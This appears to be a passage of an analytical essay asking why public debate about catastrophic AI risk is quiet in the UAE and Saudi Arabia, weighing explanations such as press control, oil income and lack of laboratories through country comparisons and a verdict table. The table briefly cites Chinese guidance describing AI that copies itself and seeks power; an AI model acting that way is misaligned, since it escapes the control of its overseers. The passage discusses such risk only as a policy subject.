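Official optimism does little to suppress debate about AI risk in the United States, where critics have their own platforms. On 22 September 2026, President Trump repeated at the UN that warnings about AI safety were a hoax, according to AsiaOne. Researchers, journalists and company executives continued to debate those warnings. A minister who dismisses the risks probably has more influence in Abu Dhabi, where most potential critics work for the state.

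Singapore fits less well, because it has no leading laboratory but a good deal of discussion. Its government made up for the lack of experts by setting up an institute and inviting scientists from abroad. The UAE could have done the same more easily than most countries, since it already has MBZUAI, TII and a company that tests models for chemical and biological dangers. "Ordinary silence" therefore describes Oman or Kuwait in 2023 well, but not Abu Dhabi in late 2026.

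It also works less well for disputes over a country's own AI programmes. Most countries have no 5-gigawatt AI campus to argue about, so their silence is not a useful comparison for the UAE's. The United States and China are better comparisons. In the United States, employees accuse their own companies of endangering everyone, and in China, an organisation in Beijing asks whether the country's open models are safe. Compared with those two countries, the UAE and Saudi Arabia do look unusually quiet.

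The coming years will test these explanations better. If the Gulf is silent because it is far from the frontier of AI development, people in Abu Dhabi should start arguing about loss of control once American companies run their best models there. If columnists are still writing only about California several years later, press control and dependence on the state will look much more important.

### Which explanations survive

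Religion is the hardest explanation to test with these countries, because none of the four has a Muslim majority. The apparent quiet in India and Brazil shows that a country can neglect the subject for reasons unrelated to Islam. Malaysia, Indonesia and Turkey would be better comparisons.

| Explanation | Most telling comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Press control | China discusses loss of control despite heavy censorship | Cannot explain silence about the general danger; probably adds to silence about home programmes |
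| A state-led economy that bets on AI | Singapore's ministers and newspapers discuss the danger openly | Fails alone; may decide who starts a debate |
| Oil income | Norway helped to lead the call for control | Adds to others, by explaining the lack of independent groups |
| Official optimism | American debate continues although the president calls the warnings a hoax | Only adds to others |
| Religion | India and Brazil seem quiet too | Hardly tested |
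| Non-binding ethics rules | China's guidance describes AI that copies itself and seeks power | Fails |
| Few laboratories, experts and campaigners | India and Brazil seem quiet; Chinese concern grew as models improved | Survives best, with Singapore as an exception |

The verdicts are tentative because luck alone could easily produce a fit as good as that of the best-fitting explanation, which fits three of the four outside countries. If all seven explanations were worthless and each had an even chance of fitting any one country, a given explanation would have a 5 in 16 chance, or about 31%, of fitting at least three of the four. The chance that at least one of the seven would do so is about 93%. This calculation treats the explanations as independent, which they are not.

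China shows that censorship can coexist with debate, but not that censorship has no effect. Censorship may also work only in combination with other causes. It might suppress debate far more in a country where most AI researchers are foreigners on work permits than in one with famous scientists whom the state wants to keep.

The evidence also differs by country. Much of the evidence on China consists of official documents and statements by eminent scientists, while the Gulf evidence is mostly newspaper articles. A fairer comparison would use the same method for every country. CARMA already has thousands of articles from 45 markets, and researchers could sort those on catastrophic risk into foreign warnings, local opinion and disputes over domestic programmes. With 45 cases instead of four, they could at least see whether press freedom, oil income or a leading laboratory is associated with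 more debate.
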